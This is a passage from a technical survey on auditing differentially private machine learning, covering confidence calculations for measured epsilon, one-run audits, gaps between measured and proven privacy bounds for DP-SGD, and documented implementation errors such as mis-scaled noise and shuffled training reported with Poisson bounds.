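Another shortcut avoids the ceiling by assuming a shape for the trade-off curve. If the curve is exactly that of a μ-GDP mechanism, one point on it determines μ, and μ determines ε at any δ. The tester can then measure the attack at a convenient FPR and calculate the TPR at an FPR of 1 in 60 million.

The confidence limits give a lower bound on μ of

μ_L = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR_U) − Φ⁻¹(FNR_U).

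With 4 false positives and 100 true positives, this is 1.64 − 0.18 = 1.46, which converts to a lower bound on ε of about 6.8 at δ = 10^-5. The direct formula gave 2.14 from the same counts. For a perfect attack on 200 models per side, the bound is about 26, compared with 4.0 from the direct formula.

The bound on μ holds whatever the shape of the curve, because a mechanism that satisfied μ-GDP with a smaller μ could not have produced those error rates. Converting it to a lower bound on ε, however, requires the assumption. A mechanism that satisfies μ-GDP has an ε no higher than the converted value, but a mechanism that fails to satisfy it can also have an ε below that value. In the randomised response survey, for example, the best attack implies a μ of 1.35, which converts to an ε of about 6.2, although the true ε is 1.10.

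Auditors have more reason to assume a Gaussian trade-off curve for DP-SGD, since the algorithm adds Gaussian noise, but Gaussian noise does not always produce such a curve. Modi and colleagues give two counterexamples.

Their counterexample for Poisson sampling uses a dataset with a single entry, either 0 or 1. The mechanism includes the entry with probability one half and adds standard normal noise. If the entry is 0, the output always comes from a normal distribution centred on 0. If the entry is 1, the output is equally likely to come from that distribution or from one centred on 1. A very high output is therefore strong evidence that the entry is 1, but a very low output is only weak evidence that it is 0, because the mechanism would produce it just as readily after skipping a 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of 0 cannot exceed 2, whereas the ratio between the normal distributions centred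 on 0 and 1 has no limit in either direction.

In the other counterexample, the attacker sees only the final output. The mechanism first draws a random number that does not depend on the data. If the number is positive, the mechanism uses the entry in a second step; otherwise it ignores the entry. The attacker faces the same pair of distributions as before, so hiding the random number changes the shape of the curve.

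In both cases, the μ that an auditor infers depends on the threshold. The best attack has a TPR of 67% at an FPR of 50%, which implies μ = 0.44, and a TPR of 5.1% at an FPR of 1%, which implies μ = 0.69. At δ = 10^-5, these convert to ε values of 1.7 and 2.9, while the true value is about 3.5. The counterexamples therefore disprove the assumption, but the shortcut underestimates ε in both of them. It can also greatly overestimate ε, as it does for randomised response.

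The assumption is reasonable for typical settings when the attacker sees every step of DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, because the exact curve is then close to Gaussian. In the CIFAR-10 example with 4 false positives and 63 true positives, making the assumption raises the measured ε from 1.6 to about 4.2, which is still below 7.45. When the attacker sees only the final model, nobody knows the shape of the curve. Auditors sometimes cite a theorem that many small steps combine into an approximately Gaussian curve, but Modi and colleagues point out that its proof assumes the attacker sees the intermediate results. The corrected figures for final-model audits in the table above still depend on the Gaussian assumption.

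Modi and colleagues use both shortcuts for their main results, partly to avoid making a defence they propose look better than it is, but they also report results without them. The table gives their results for 1,000 models trained with ordinary DP-SGD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a proven ε of 10. The ranges come from three ways of dividing the models between choosing the threshold and evaluating it.

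| Conversion to ε | Threshold chosen on the evaluation models | Threshold chosen on separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian curve assumed | 4.01 | 1.86 to 2.87 |
| Direct formula | 1.44 | 0.13 to 1.16 |

The formally certified value is at most 1.16, less than a third of the headline figure. In their experiments, Modi and colleagues found that holding models back often lowered the measured ε by a factor of 3 to 10, and that a Bonferroni correction often reduced it to almost zero. Some of this reduction is due to the small number of models, and it is weak evidence of how much the mechanism actually leaks.

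### What "empirical epsilon" can mean

Papers and software often report an "empirical epsilon" without specifying which of these calculations produced it. For example, Melis and colleagues describe the output of PrivacyGuard, Meta's auditing software, as a lower bound on ε. Their method computes ε at about 200 thresholds on many random subsamples of the canaries, which gives a 95% confidence interval for each threshold. But they define the final "empirical epsilon" as the highest upper end among these intervals.

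That number is not a lower bound in the sense used here, which would come from the lower end of an interval, with a correction for the choice of threshold. This difference can affect whether an audit counts as finding any leakage. For one attack on a CIFAR-10 model, Melis and colleagues report an interval from −0.75 to 1.76 at a TPR of 1%. Because the lower end is negative, the result does not establish any leakage, even though the upper end suggests substantial leakage.

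The upper end describes only the attack that the tester ran, so it is not an upper bound on the true ε either. Even for the best possible attack, data can't supply such a bound without further assumptions, because an output too rare to appear in the sample could be extremely revealing. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Alabi, 2026) shows this for Rényi divergence, the quantity that Rényi differential privacy limits. A lower confidence limit on the divergence needs no assumptions about the distribution, but a useful upper limit does.

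However, their lower limit at 95% confidence is 3.0 below the estimate at order 2 and 12 below it at order 1.25. The highest estimates from their new method, with 500 models per side, were 2.75 and 4.58 at these orders, so none of the lower limits would be above zero. They also derive a different interval, but its width grows with the number of parameters in the neural network that estimates the divergence. Their results are best read as estimates of leakage rather than formal lower bounds.

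The example with 200 models per side shows how much the choice of calculation matters. All the values below come from the same 4 false positives and 100 true positives.

| What "empirical epsilon" might denote | Value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence limit, direct formula | 2.14 | True ε is at least this, with 95% confidence, if the tester fixed the threshold beforehand |
| Observed rates, direct formula | 3.22 | An estimate with no stated confidence |
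| Upper confidence limit, direct formula | 4.6 | A limit on what this attack achieves at this threshold |
| Lower confidence limit on μ, converted to ε | 6.8 | A lower bound only if the trade-off curve is Gaussian |

### Auditing with one training run

Training hundreds of models is impractical for a large neural network, but Steinke and colleagues showed how to obtain a valid lower bound from a single training run. The tester prepares m canaries and flips a separate fair coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the tester scores all the canaries, guesses "in" for the highest-scoring ones and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. The number of correct guesses determines the bound on ε.

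Clopper–Pearson limits for the two error rates don't apply here because all the guesses depend on the same model and so are not independent. Treating the canaries as one large group would be valid, but it would measure the effect of adding or removing all of them together. Modi and colleagues ran a group audit of this kind with 500 mislabelled images and measured 3.54 for the whole group. They caution that there is no formal way to convert this figure into an ε for one image.

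The separate coin flips solve this problem. If δ = 0, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and Steinke and colleagues prove that this holds even for someone who knows which other guesses were correct. So the chance of getting at least k of r guesses right is no higher than the chance of getting at least k heads in r independent flips of a coin that lands heads with that maximum probability. If 900 out of 1,000 guesses are correct, for example, a binomial calculation gives a lower limit of about 88.3% for the probability of heads at 95% confidence, and hence an ε of at least 2.0. When δ is above zero, the proof adds a small term for rare outputs that could reveal many canaries at once.

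The number of guesses still limits the lower bound on ε that the audit can certify. With 100 guesses, all correct, the bound is 3.5. With 5,000 it is at most 7.4, and the allowance for δ lowers it further. But adding canaries takes far less computation than training more models, and in the CIFAR-10 experiment, auditing with 5,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy only from 78% to 76%.

The resulting bound is looser. This experiment measured 1.8 where the proven ε was 4. Much of this gap comes from the method itself. Its proof compares the attacker's guesses with randomised response, in which each guess can have a 98% chance of being right at ε = 4. With Gaussian noise at the same ε and δ = 10^-5, the best attacker who guesses on every canary is right only 68% of the time. Guessing only on the canaries with the most extreme scores raises the accuracy but leaves fewer guesses. By a rough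 calculation, the best possible attacker with 5,000 canaries would guess on about 225 of them, get about 206 right, and certify an ε just under 2. A measured 1.8 is therefore close to the most this audit could have found, and it is compatible with a true ε of 4.

Xiang and colleagues also observe that the method is not tight for the Gaussian mechanism, no matter how carefully the tester tunes it. They treat each canary as one bit of information sent through a noisy channel and test the guesses against a full trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. They report that this gives tight bounds for common mechanisms and needs far fewer observations.

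A one-run audit by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), which PrivacyGuard includes, also uses a trade-off curve. In practice, it tests a family of μ-GDP curves, finds the largest μ that the guesses rule out, and converts it to ε. This gives higher values of ε than the original method, but the conversion again relies on the curve being Gaussian.

Selection bias also affects both the original method and this version, because the testers try several numbers of guesses and report the best result. Steinke and colleagues acknowledged this but called it a "minor issue" that auditors commonly ignore, and noted that the full version of their paper contains a correction. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* repeats both audits and compares the original rule with a valid one that uses half of the canaries to choose the number of guesses and the other half to compute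 the bound.

| Proven ε | Original one-run method | Corrected | Trade-off curve version | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.65 | 2.69 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

The correction lowers the results by 13% to 41%, which is considerable at small ε. The DKW band can't be used here because it requires independent scores. The same paper mentions a newer one-run analysis for attackers who see every step, which avoids the problem because it doesn't select a number of guesses.

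One-run audits are much weaker when the attacker sees only the final model. Modi and colleagues ran one with 500 mislabelled images on a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 10, and got a lower bound of 0.20. Adding canaries doesn't reliably help in this setting. The tester needs enough of them to be confident of the result, but Steinke and colleagues suggest that if there are too many, the model lacks the capacity to memorise them all.

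Zero-run audits test an already trained model, with no canaries and no extra training. They compare the model's training records with records that were not used to train it. Some use data that the trainer held out, and others use newer data and try to correct for differences between old and new records. The one-run proof relies on the coin flips to ensure that included and excluded canaries differ only by chance, so a zero-run audit needs a substitute for them. The trainer's choice of held-out records can be that substitute if it was random. If the audit uses newer data, the confounding described in section 4 returns, and the lower bound is only as trustworthy as the correction for it.

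## Why the measured value falls below the proven one

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, attacked CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 8. They measured an ε of about 7 when the attacker saw every training step and chose the canary's gradients, but about 1.6 when the attacker could only add an image to the training data and inspect the final model.

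Four things can separate a measured value from a proven one: loose accounting, an attacker weaker than the proof assumes, an attack weaker than the best one available to that attacker, and a finite number of samples. They add up exactly if three intermediate values have names:

- ε_full is the true ε against an attacker with everything the proof allows, which includes sight of every intermediate model and control of the dataset, the starting weights and the canary's gradients.
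- ε_access is the highest value that any attack could reach with the access that the attacker actually has.
- ε_attack is the value that the tester's own attack would reach with unlimited training runs.

Then

proven − measured = (proven − ε_full) + (ε_full − ε_access) + (ε_access − ε_attack) + (ε_attack − measured).

| Part of the gap | Cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| proven − ε_full | Loose accounting | Give the attacker everything the proof allows and see what gap remains |
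| ε_full − ε_access | Weaker attacker | Prove a lower bound on privacy loss with full access and an upper bound with less, or find an attack with less access that closes the gap |
| ε_access − ε_attack | Weaker attack | Keep the access and the number of runs fixed, and change the canary |
| ε_attack − measured | Finite samples | Keep the attack fixed, and add runs or change the confidence calculation |

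If the proof is correct, none of these parts can be negative, except that luck or the statistical shortcuts in section 5 can push a measured value above ε_attack.

The total gap can be misleading, as the CIFAR-10 model of De and colleagues shows. They reported an ε of 8, but with 200 models on each side even the best possible attack would certify only about 1.6 (section 5), a gap of 6.4. Loose accounting explains about 0.55 of that gap, because a numerical accountant gives 7.45 for the same run. Finite samples explain the other 5.85.

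### When the attacker sees every step

Early audits left large gaps between the measured and proven values. In 2020, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea planted poisoned examples in the training data and tried to detect them from the final model. They started every model from the same weights to reduce the variation between runs. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports that this method gave higher values than ordinary membership inference, though still far below the proven bounds. Some researchers suspected that the proofs for DP-SGD were overly cautious.

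*Adversary Instantiation*, a 2021 paper by Nasr and colleagues, measured ε while giving the attacker progressively more power. The measured ε came close to the proven one when the attacker chose the whole dataset and left it empty, so that the model trained either on the canary alone or on nothing. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, the measured ε was below 1 at a proven ε of 8, even though the attacker saw every training step and could insert gradients. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues asked whether the proof might be tight only for worst-case datasets.

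"Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning" (2023) showed that the proven bound is close to tight even for ordinary datasets. At each step, the trainer draws two batches and adds a canary gradient to one of them. This gradient is zero for every weight except one, where it equals the clipping threshold. The attacker measures how far each noisy gradient sum points in the canary's direction. The other examples contribute almost nothing to any single weight, so the measurement is nearly pure noise for one batch and noise plus a known shift for the other. Every step provides a new pair of observations, so the audit needs two training runs instead of thousands.

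The table gives results for a Wide ResNet, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. All columns use the same attack and differ only in the statistics.

| Proven ε | Direct formula | Trade-off curve | Trade-off curve, Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

At a proven ε of 8, using the mechanism's trade-off curve instead of the direct formula closes about half of the gap. In a simpler test where the curve was exactly Gaussian, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations to reach the proven value with the direct formula, but only 1,000 with the curve. The Bayesian intervals in the last column are even narrower, but they depend on a prior and don't provide the same guarantee as a confidence limit.

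The dataset made little difference. At a proven ε of 8, the audit measured 6.40 on shopping records and 7.14 on images of random pixels, using the trade-off curve and ordinary confidence limits for both.

These numbers have two weaknesses as evidence about accounting. Nasr and colleagues measured the leakage of single steps and combined the results with an accountant, so any looseness in the accountant would raise both the measured and the proven value. They also chose the threshold using the evaluation data, which inflates the measured values (section 5).

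The stronger evidence is mathematical. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) writes out the best test for an attacker who sees every step, which multiplies the likelihood ratios from all the steps. The ratios compare the same two distributions that numerical accountants for Poisson sampling start from (section 2), so an attacker with full access can reach the bound those accountants compute. For this form of DP-SGD, ε_full therefore equals the numerical bound up to rounding, and the accounting part of a gap is only what a looser accountant adds.

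### When the attacker sees only the final model

Most trainers publish only the final model, and most attackers can supply data but not gradients. Nasr and colleagues therefore removed two of the attacker's powers, one at a time: seeing every training step and inserting gradients. When the attacker could still see every step but had to insert an image, the attacker could choose one whose gradient was nearly at right angles to the average gradient of the other examples. For the Wide ResNet, this brought the measured value close to the proven one when the proven value was below 10. For a smaller convolutional network on the same data, a large gap remained between the two values.

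Hiding the steps as well had a much bigger effect. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a blank or mislabelled image and 1,000 without, and used the final model's confidence in the image's label as the score. This produced the value of 1.6 at a proven ε of 8. The smaller network and the shopping records gave lower values, and the random images gave no value above zero.

The attack itself detects the canary easily when no noise hides it. When the same authors trained models with clipping but no noise, a similar attack measured between 23 and 41, and the highest value possible with their number of models was 44. This doesn't show that the attack is the best one when noise is present. Nasr and colleagues also note that they could not separate the effect of hiding the steps from that of random sampling, which makes the Gaussian approximation less accurate.

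Annamalai and De Cristofaro removed the second complication by putting every example in every batch. They also changed the starting weights, which DP-SGD's guarantee allows because it holds for any starting weights. They trained the model without privacy on half the data, then audited private training on the other half. In an already trained model, ordinary examples produce small gradients, so a blank image's gradient stands out. For each setting, they trained 100 models with the blank image and 100 without, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

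| Proven ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pre-trained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pre-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

In the MNIST experiment at ε = 10, five rounds of pre-training cut the average length of the ordinary gradients from 1.00 to 0.51 and raised the measured ε from 3.41 to 6.48. Ordinary gradients interfere with the measurement because an attacker who sees only the final model can't subtract them. They differ from run to run because the noise sends each run along a different path. Smaller datasets also reduce this interference. With 100 training images instead of 25,000, the measured ε for CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 rose from 4.96 to 7.01.

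The small number of models is the simpler explanation for the values near zero in the top row. With 100 models on each side, even a perfect attack would normally give a certified lower bound of zero when the proven ε is 1, because the confidence limits are wider than the effect.

Random starting weights can lower the measured value because the attack is weaker or because the attacker has less access, depending on who controls the weights. Someone who uploads a pre-trained model for others to fine-tune can choose the weights, so a test with random weights uses a weaker attack than that person could carry out. If the trainer draws the weights at random, nobody outside can choose them, and the difference between 0.69 and 4.96 comes from weaker access. The mechanism's proven bound has to cover both situations.

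These results used both of the statistical shortcuts from section 5 and would be lower without them.

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, studied an attacker who chooses all of the canary's gradients before training starts and sees only the final model. Choosing the gradients directly avoids a weakness of image canaries, whose gradients change during training and may be shorter than the clipping length. The simplest version of the attack picks one weight at random, pushes it by the full clipping length each time the canary appears, and checks how far it has moved by the end of training.

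When the canary's gradient entered every step, this attack matched the proven bound on two CIFAR-10 networks, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection. In a network with only 68 weights, the other examples interfered more, and the attacker had to simulate the training first to find a weight that would otherwise change little. Random starting weights hardly affected these attacks, though they had a large effect on the results with the blank image. Starting weights change how strongly an image can influence the model, which doesn't matter to an attacker who sets the gradients directly.

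The attack fell short of the bound when the canary entered only every 5th or every 25th step. Cebere and colleagues trained for longer in these cases, so that the canary always entered 250 steps and the proven ε stayed the same. The shift in the chosen weight also stayed the same, but the extra steps added noise to it. If the proven ε is 7.45, a rough calculation that ignores the other examples gives the attack a maximum ε of 7.45 with the canary in every step, about 2.9 with the canary in every 5th step and about 1.2 with the canary in every 25th.

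Either a better attack could close the gap between the measured and proven values, or hiding the training steps protects a record that training uses only occasionally. More experiments with the same attack can't show which explanation is correct.

### When hiding the steps provably helps

Theorists have proved tighter bounds for an attacker who sees only the final model, mostly for convex losses. On a convex loss, which has a single valley, a small enough gradient step never moves two models further apart. The displacement caused by Jessie's record therefore can't grow after the step that used it, while each later step adds new noise. Annamalai traces this effect, called privacy amplification by iteration, to 2018 work by Feldman and colleagues on a single pass over the data.

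Later results cover many passes. Ye and Shokri proved in 2022 that hiding the steps gives a better bound if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. That year, Altschuler and Talwar showed that for smooth convex losses, the privacy loss stops growing after a certain number of steps if the weights are confined to a bounded region.

An invented model with one weight and a quadratic loss shows how this happens. Each step moves the weight a tenth of the way towards its optimum and then adds noise. A displacement from one step therefore shrinks to 90% at the next step and 81% at the one after. If Jessie's image pushes the weight by the full clipping length at every step, the total displacement approaches 10 clipping lengths. Earlier noise shrinks too, so the standard deviation of the accumulated noise approaches 2.29 times that of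 one step. With a noise multiplier of 9.4, the final weights with and without her image are then 10/(2.29 × 9.4), or 0.46, standard deviations apart. This gives an ε of about 1.8 at δ = 10^-5, no matter how long training continues. For an attacker who saw all 2,000 steps, the distance would be 4.76 and ε would be about 31, as in section 2.

This benefit disappears if the loss is linear, because without curvature old displacements don't shrink. After 2,000 steps, the final weight alone gives the same distance of 4.76. Hiding the steps can still help if the batches are random, because the final weight doesn't show when the big jumps occurred. Annamalai cites a result by Choquette-Choo and colleagues that, for linear losses, the final model leaks exactly as much as a single Gaussian mechanism that adds all the noise at once and shifts the output by the number of batches that included the record.

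With the CIFAR-10 run's settings, this formula lowers ε from 7.45 by less than 0.1, because each image is in a third of the batches and individual jumps are hard to detect anyway. For the run in section 2 with a noise multiplier of 0.8 and a sampling rate of 0.001, it lowers ε from 0.80 to about 0.45. Even in a case that theory handles completely, hiding the steps can lower ε by almost nothing or by nearly a factor of two.

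The argument fails at its first step for neural networks, because their losses are non-convex and a gradient step can move two nearby models further apart. A small change caused by Jessie's record may therefore determine which of two low-loss regions the model ends up in. Later steps then amplify the evidence of that record instead of obscuring it.

Annamalai designed a loss function for which hiding the intermediate steps of DP-SGD does not reduce leakage. The model's weights store a running likelihood ratio, and each gradient update adds the evidence from the latest step. The final model therefore contains everything an attacker could have learned from all the steps. An audit of DP-SGD with this loss matched the proven bound, though it used the observed error rates without confidence limits. Because of this counterexample, no theorem can guarantee that hiding the steps reduces leakage for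 every loss function.

Cebere and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different construction, and found a limit to it. In their simulation, the canary enters only the first step. They designed the loss so that the weight's position after that step determines which way all the later gradients push it. Clipping limits this push to the batch size times the clipping length, and the push has to overcome the noise. When batches were large relative to the noise, the measured ε was the same after 25 steps as after one. With small batches, it fell at first and then levelled off above zero. In the convex case, by contrast, the leakage from an early step keeps falling towards zero.

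They regard the small-batch result as strong evidence that hiding the steps can help in non-convex training, though the failure of one attack is not a proof. They also point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes large batches, so the two papers don't conflict.

The CIFAR-10 run of De and colleagues used an average batch of 16,384 images and a noise multiplier of 9.4, which puts it far into the large-batch range. In that range, a worst-case loss could preserve all the evidence. The loss of a real image classifier probably helps the attacker much less, but nobody has proved a useful bound based on this. Cebere and colleagues mention one result for non-convex losses, by Asoodeh and Diaz, but consider its conditions unrealistic for large networks because the weights must either stay within a bounded region or be pulled strongly towards zero.

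### How much depends on the canary

In 2026, the gap is still wide in what is probably the most realistic attack setting, where the attacker plants one image, doesn't choose the starting weights and sees only the final model. Modi and colleagues tested several canaries under these conditions on a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven ε of 10. They used 400 models for each canary and kept everything else the same.

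| Canary | How the tester makes it | Measured ε, with both shortcuts | Measured ε, direct formula and separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | Gives a random training image a wrong label | 0.47 | 0 |
| Adversarial image | Alters an image in small steps until the model predicts a chosen class | 1.14 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | Builds an input along the direction in which the training data vary least | 2.93 | 0 to 0.49 |

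A tester who tried only the mislabelled image would have reported less than a sixth of the ClipBKD value. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea introduced ClipBKD in their 2020 audit. It works well because it uses a direction in which ordinary examples have little influence on the model.

The last column shows that none of these audits formally certifies much leakage, as expected with so few models. The ranking of the canaries still seems real. When Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on separate models but kept the Gaussian assumption, ClipBKD still gave between 1.5 and 2.8, and neither of the other canaries exceeded 0.3. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, since another mislabelled image in the same paper gave 0.73 instead of 0.47.

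The best canary also depends on the data. A blank image gave the highest value on MNIST, 3.71, ahead of ClipBKD at 3.46, but only 0.46 on the small CIFAR-10 network. A tester can't know in advance which canary will work best, and trying several requires a statistical correction.

Modi and colleagues also propose a defence that regularly removes the training examples with the largest gradients. The defence lowered the measured value for ClipBKD from 2.93 to 0, though they prove that it leaves the bound of 10 unchanged. They suggest that either the true ε is now smaller than theory can show or existing attacks miss some of the leakage. In the terms used here, the drop could be in ε_access or only in ε_attack, and an audit with existing canaries can't distinguish the two cases.

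An attacker who plants an image can sometimes largely control its gradient too. Cebere and colleagues cite work by Feng and Tramèr on "privacy backdoors", in which an attacker designs a model's architecture and starting weights so that a chosen input affects almost only one weight throughout training. Anyone who fine-tunes a model from an untrusted source could give an attacker nearly the power that the gradient audits assume.

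### Which explanations need no further evidence

A reader can check two of the four explanations by calculation. For finite samples, the reader can calculate what a perfect attack would have certified with the same number of runs and the same formula. If that is close to the measured value, as with 1.6 for the CIFAR-10 run, the audit is no evidence that the true ε is below the proven one. For loose accounting, the reader can recalculate the bound with a numerical accountant and attribute the difference to the original accounting. With Poisson sampling and full access, the recalculated bound has no further slack. This doesn't apply to shuffled training, where the reported ε may not be an upper bound at all.

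To claim that leakage is lower because the attacker sees only the final model, a report needs a proof whose conditions the training meets. Such a proof may exist for a strongly convex loss, and the report should then give the better bound as its proven ε. Convexity alone is not enough. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also audited a pre-trained network with only its last layer fine-tuned, which amounts to logistic regression and so has a convex loss. At a proven ε of 10, they measured 7.69 from ordinary starting weights and 8.30 from pre-trained ones, so 25 hidden steps had offered little protection. For training whole neural networks, the claim is a reasonable conjecture with some experimental support.

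The remaining explanation is that a better attack exists. This is always possible, and past results suggest taking it seriously. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker sees every training step, the measured value at a proven ε of 8 rose from below 1 in 2021 to 5.80 in 2023, or 7.09 with Bayesian intervals. The increase came partly from better statistics and partly from better canaries, while the algorithm and its proof stayed the same. Any gap left after the two calculations may be real protection or an attack that nobody has found yet. Until someone proves a tighter bound, the proven ε is the only upper limit a reader can rely on.

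## When the measured value exceeds the proven one

When an audit returns a lower bound above the claimed ε, there is probably an error somewhere, because a valid audit rarely returns such a bound when the claim is correct. The proof may be wrong, the code may not do what the proof describes, or the privacy accountant's settings may not match the training run. The claim may also be true if the audit tested something the claim doesn't cover. The measured value alone can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the proof and the code.

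### Noise too small by a factor of 4,096

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer of the network instead of whole gradients. The method's published code trained a model on MNIST to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10^-5.

To choose a canary, the auditors mislabelled 25 test images, trained 1,000 models with each, and kept the image that gave the highest lower bound on ε. They used another 2,000 models to choose a threshold on the loss. Then they discarded these models and trained 200,000 new ones, half of them with the canary. The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of those trained without it. The confidence limits put the TPR above 4.49% and the FPR below 0.274%, so ε is at least 2.79, with a chance of error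 below 1 in 10 billion. Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models, or about 8 hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim of 0.21 with 99% confidence.

The cause was a mistake in calculating the sensitivity. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, which divided each image's signal by 4,096 before clipping. The clipping limit applied to the divided signal, so the sensitivity should not have been divided as well, but the code divided it by 4,096. Because the noise is proportional to the sensitivity, it was too small by the same factor. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise.

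Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier, very similar mistakes. They suggest a test that needs no attack, which is to check that the length of a batch's gradient doesn't exceed the number of examples times the claimed sensitivity. The original code fails this check. The value of 2.79 is based only on the final model's loss on one image, so the true ε could be much higher.

### Shuffled training with a Poisson bound

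Many developers shuffle their data but report the ε for Poisson sampling, because nobody has a practical way to compute the bound for shuffling. Annamalai and colleagues took 101 combinations of training settings from De and colleagues' paper on image classifiers and Li and colleagues' paper on language models. For each combination, they ran a simplified mechanism 10 million times instead of attacking the published models. In this mechanism, every record contributes a single number rather than a gradient.

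In the test, Jessie's record contributes +1, a blank in its place contributes 0, and every other record contributes −1. In each pass over the data, one batch total is therefore higher than the rest, by 2 if her record is present and by 1 if the blank is. The attacker doesn't know which batch this is, so the best method is to add up the likelihoods for every possible position in each case and take the ratio of the two sums. The attacker then multiplies the ratios from all the passes.

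| Dataset | Noise multiplier | Batches per pass | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.73 | 781 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.87 | 195 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 11 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

About two-thirds of the combinations showed a substantial excess. Annamalai and colleagues chose the threshold on the evaluation data, which might explain the small excess for CIFAR-10 but not the one for MNLI. The MNLI result means shuffled training with those settings does not guarantee an ε of 3. The published language model may still leak less than 12.73, since real gradients are less closely aligned than these numbers.

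The same authors also audited real training, on 10,000 images of clothing in batches of 100. With a million observations for each setting, they measured values of 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78 against claimed values of 1, 2 and 4. The attacker chose the gradients of the canary and of one other record in each batch. With batches of 1,000, the measured values exceeded the claimed ones only slightly, and only in some settings.

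These findings also affect the CIFAR-10 model with an ε of 7.45. According to Annamalai and colleagues, De and colleagues state that they trained with shuffling. The 7.45 is therefore proven for the same settings under Poisson sampling, but not for the model they trained. The difference may be small, because that run had a lot of noise and only about three batches per pass, but it has no proven limit.

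Some programs cut the data into batches and then shuffle only the order of the batches, so the same records always stay together. This mistake leaks more information, and at a claimed ε of 0.1 it raised the measured value from 0.09 to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found the pattern in 290 files on GitHub, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled first. Those files were for ordinary training, so they are evidence that the habit is common but not that any privacy claims were broken.

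### The dispute over dividing by the batch size

In May 2026, Wang, Cui and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard analysis of DP-SGD covers the wrong mechanism. Accountants analyse the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but training code then divides that sum, usually by the expected batch size, which is the number of records N times the sampling rate. If N is public, the division is harmless post-processing. Under add/remove adjacency, however, N is larger by one when Jessie's record is present, so the code divides by a slightly larger number and the noise becomes slightly smaller. An attacker who knows the settings can measure the size of the noise, and a model with many weights provides many samples of it.

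Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods and found that the measured leakage exceeded the standard one-step bound for all four. They ran 10,000 trials for each result. The neighbouring datasets had 4 and 5 records, so the noise differed by a fifth, and the models had from about 20,000 to more than a million weights.

The dispute is about large datasets, since a model trained on five records isn't useful. For large datasets, the paper offers calculations instead of audits. For the full MNIST training set, the guarantee Wang and colleagues can prove is noticeably weaker than the standard one when the code divides by the expected batch size. They acknowledge that a weaker proven guarantee shows only a potential violation unless the analysis is exact. Their analysis is exact only when every record is in every batch.

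A rough calculation suggests that the concern is real under their assumptions. With 60,000 records and 1.5 million weights, the size of the noise differs by one part in 60,000. An attacker who looks only at that size gets a μ of about 0.03 from one step and about 0.9 from 1,000 steps. The 1,000-step value corresponds to an ε of about 3.9 at δ = 10^-5, on top of anything the gradients reveal.

The divisor has varied between versions of Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. Wang and colleagues found versions that divide by the actual batch size, the expected size, and the expected size rounded down. Rounding usually gives both datasets the same divisor, but when it doesn't, the divisors differ by more than they would without rounding. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, 59,999 records give a divisor of 299 and 60,000 give 300, so the noise changes by one part in 300. An earlier audit of Opacus by Cebere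 and colleagues measured about 2.5 on a small dataset where the accountant gave 1.2, but found the accounting tight for large datasets. Wang and colleagues dispute that large datasets are safe.

There appears to be no published reply yet. According to Wang and colleagues, Lebeda and colleagues had already pointed out that dividing by the expected batch size may break the standard guarantee, but gave no formal analysis or audit. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) notes that add/remove adjacency makes the dataset's size private, and uses zero-out adjacency to avoid the problem. Replacing Jessie's record with a blank leaves N unchanged, so the trainer can publish N and divide by the expected batch size without affecting the standard bound.

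The criticism therefore holds for a claim under strict add/remove adjacency if the divisor depends on a secret N. It does not refute the same ε under zero-out adjacency, or under add/remove adjacency with a divisor chosen independently of the data. Dividing by the actual batch size needs a separate analysis under either adjacency, because that size is random even when N is public.

### False alarms

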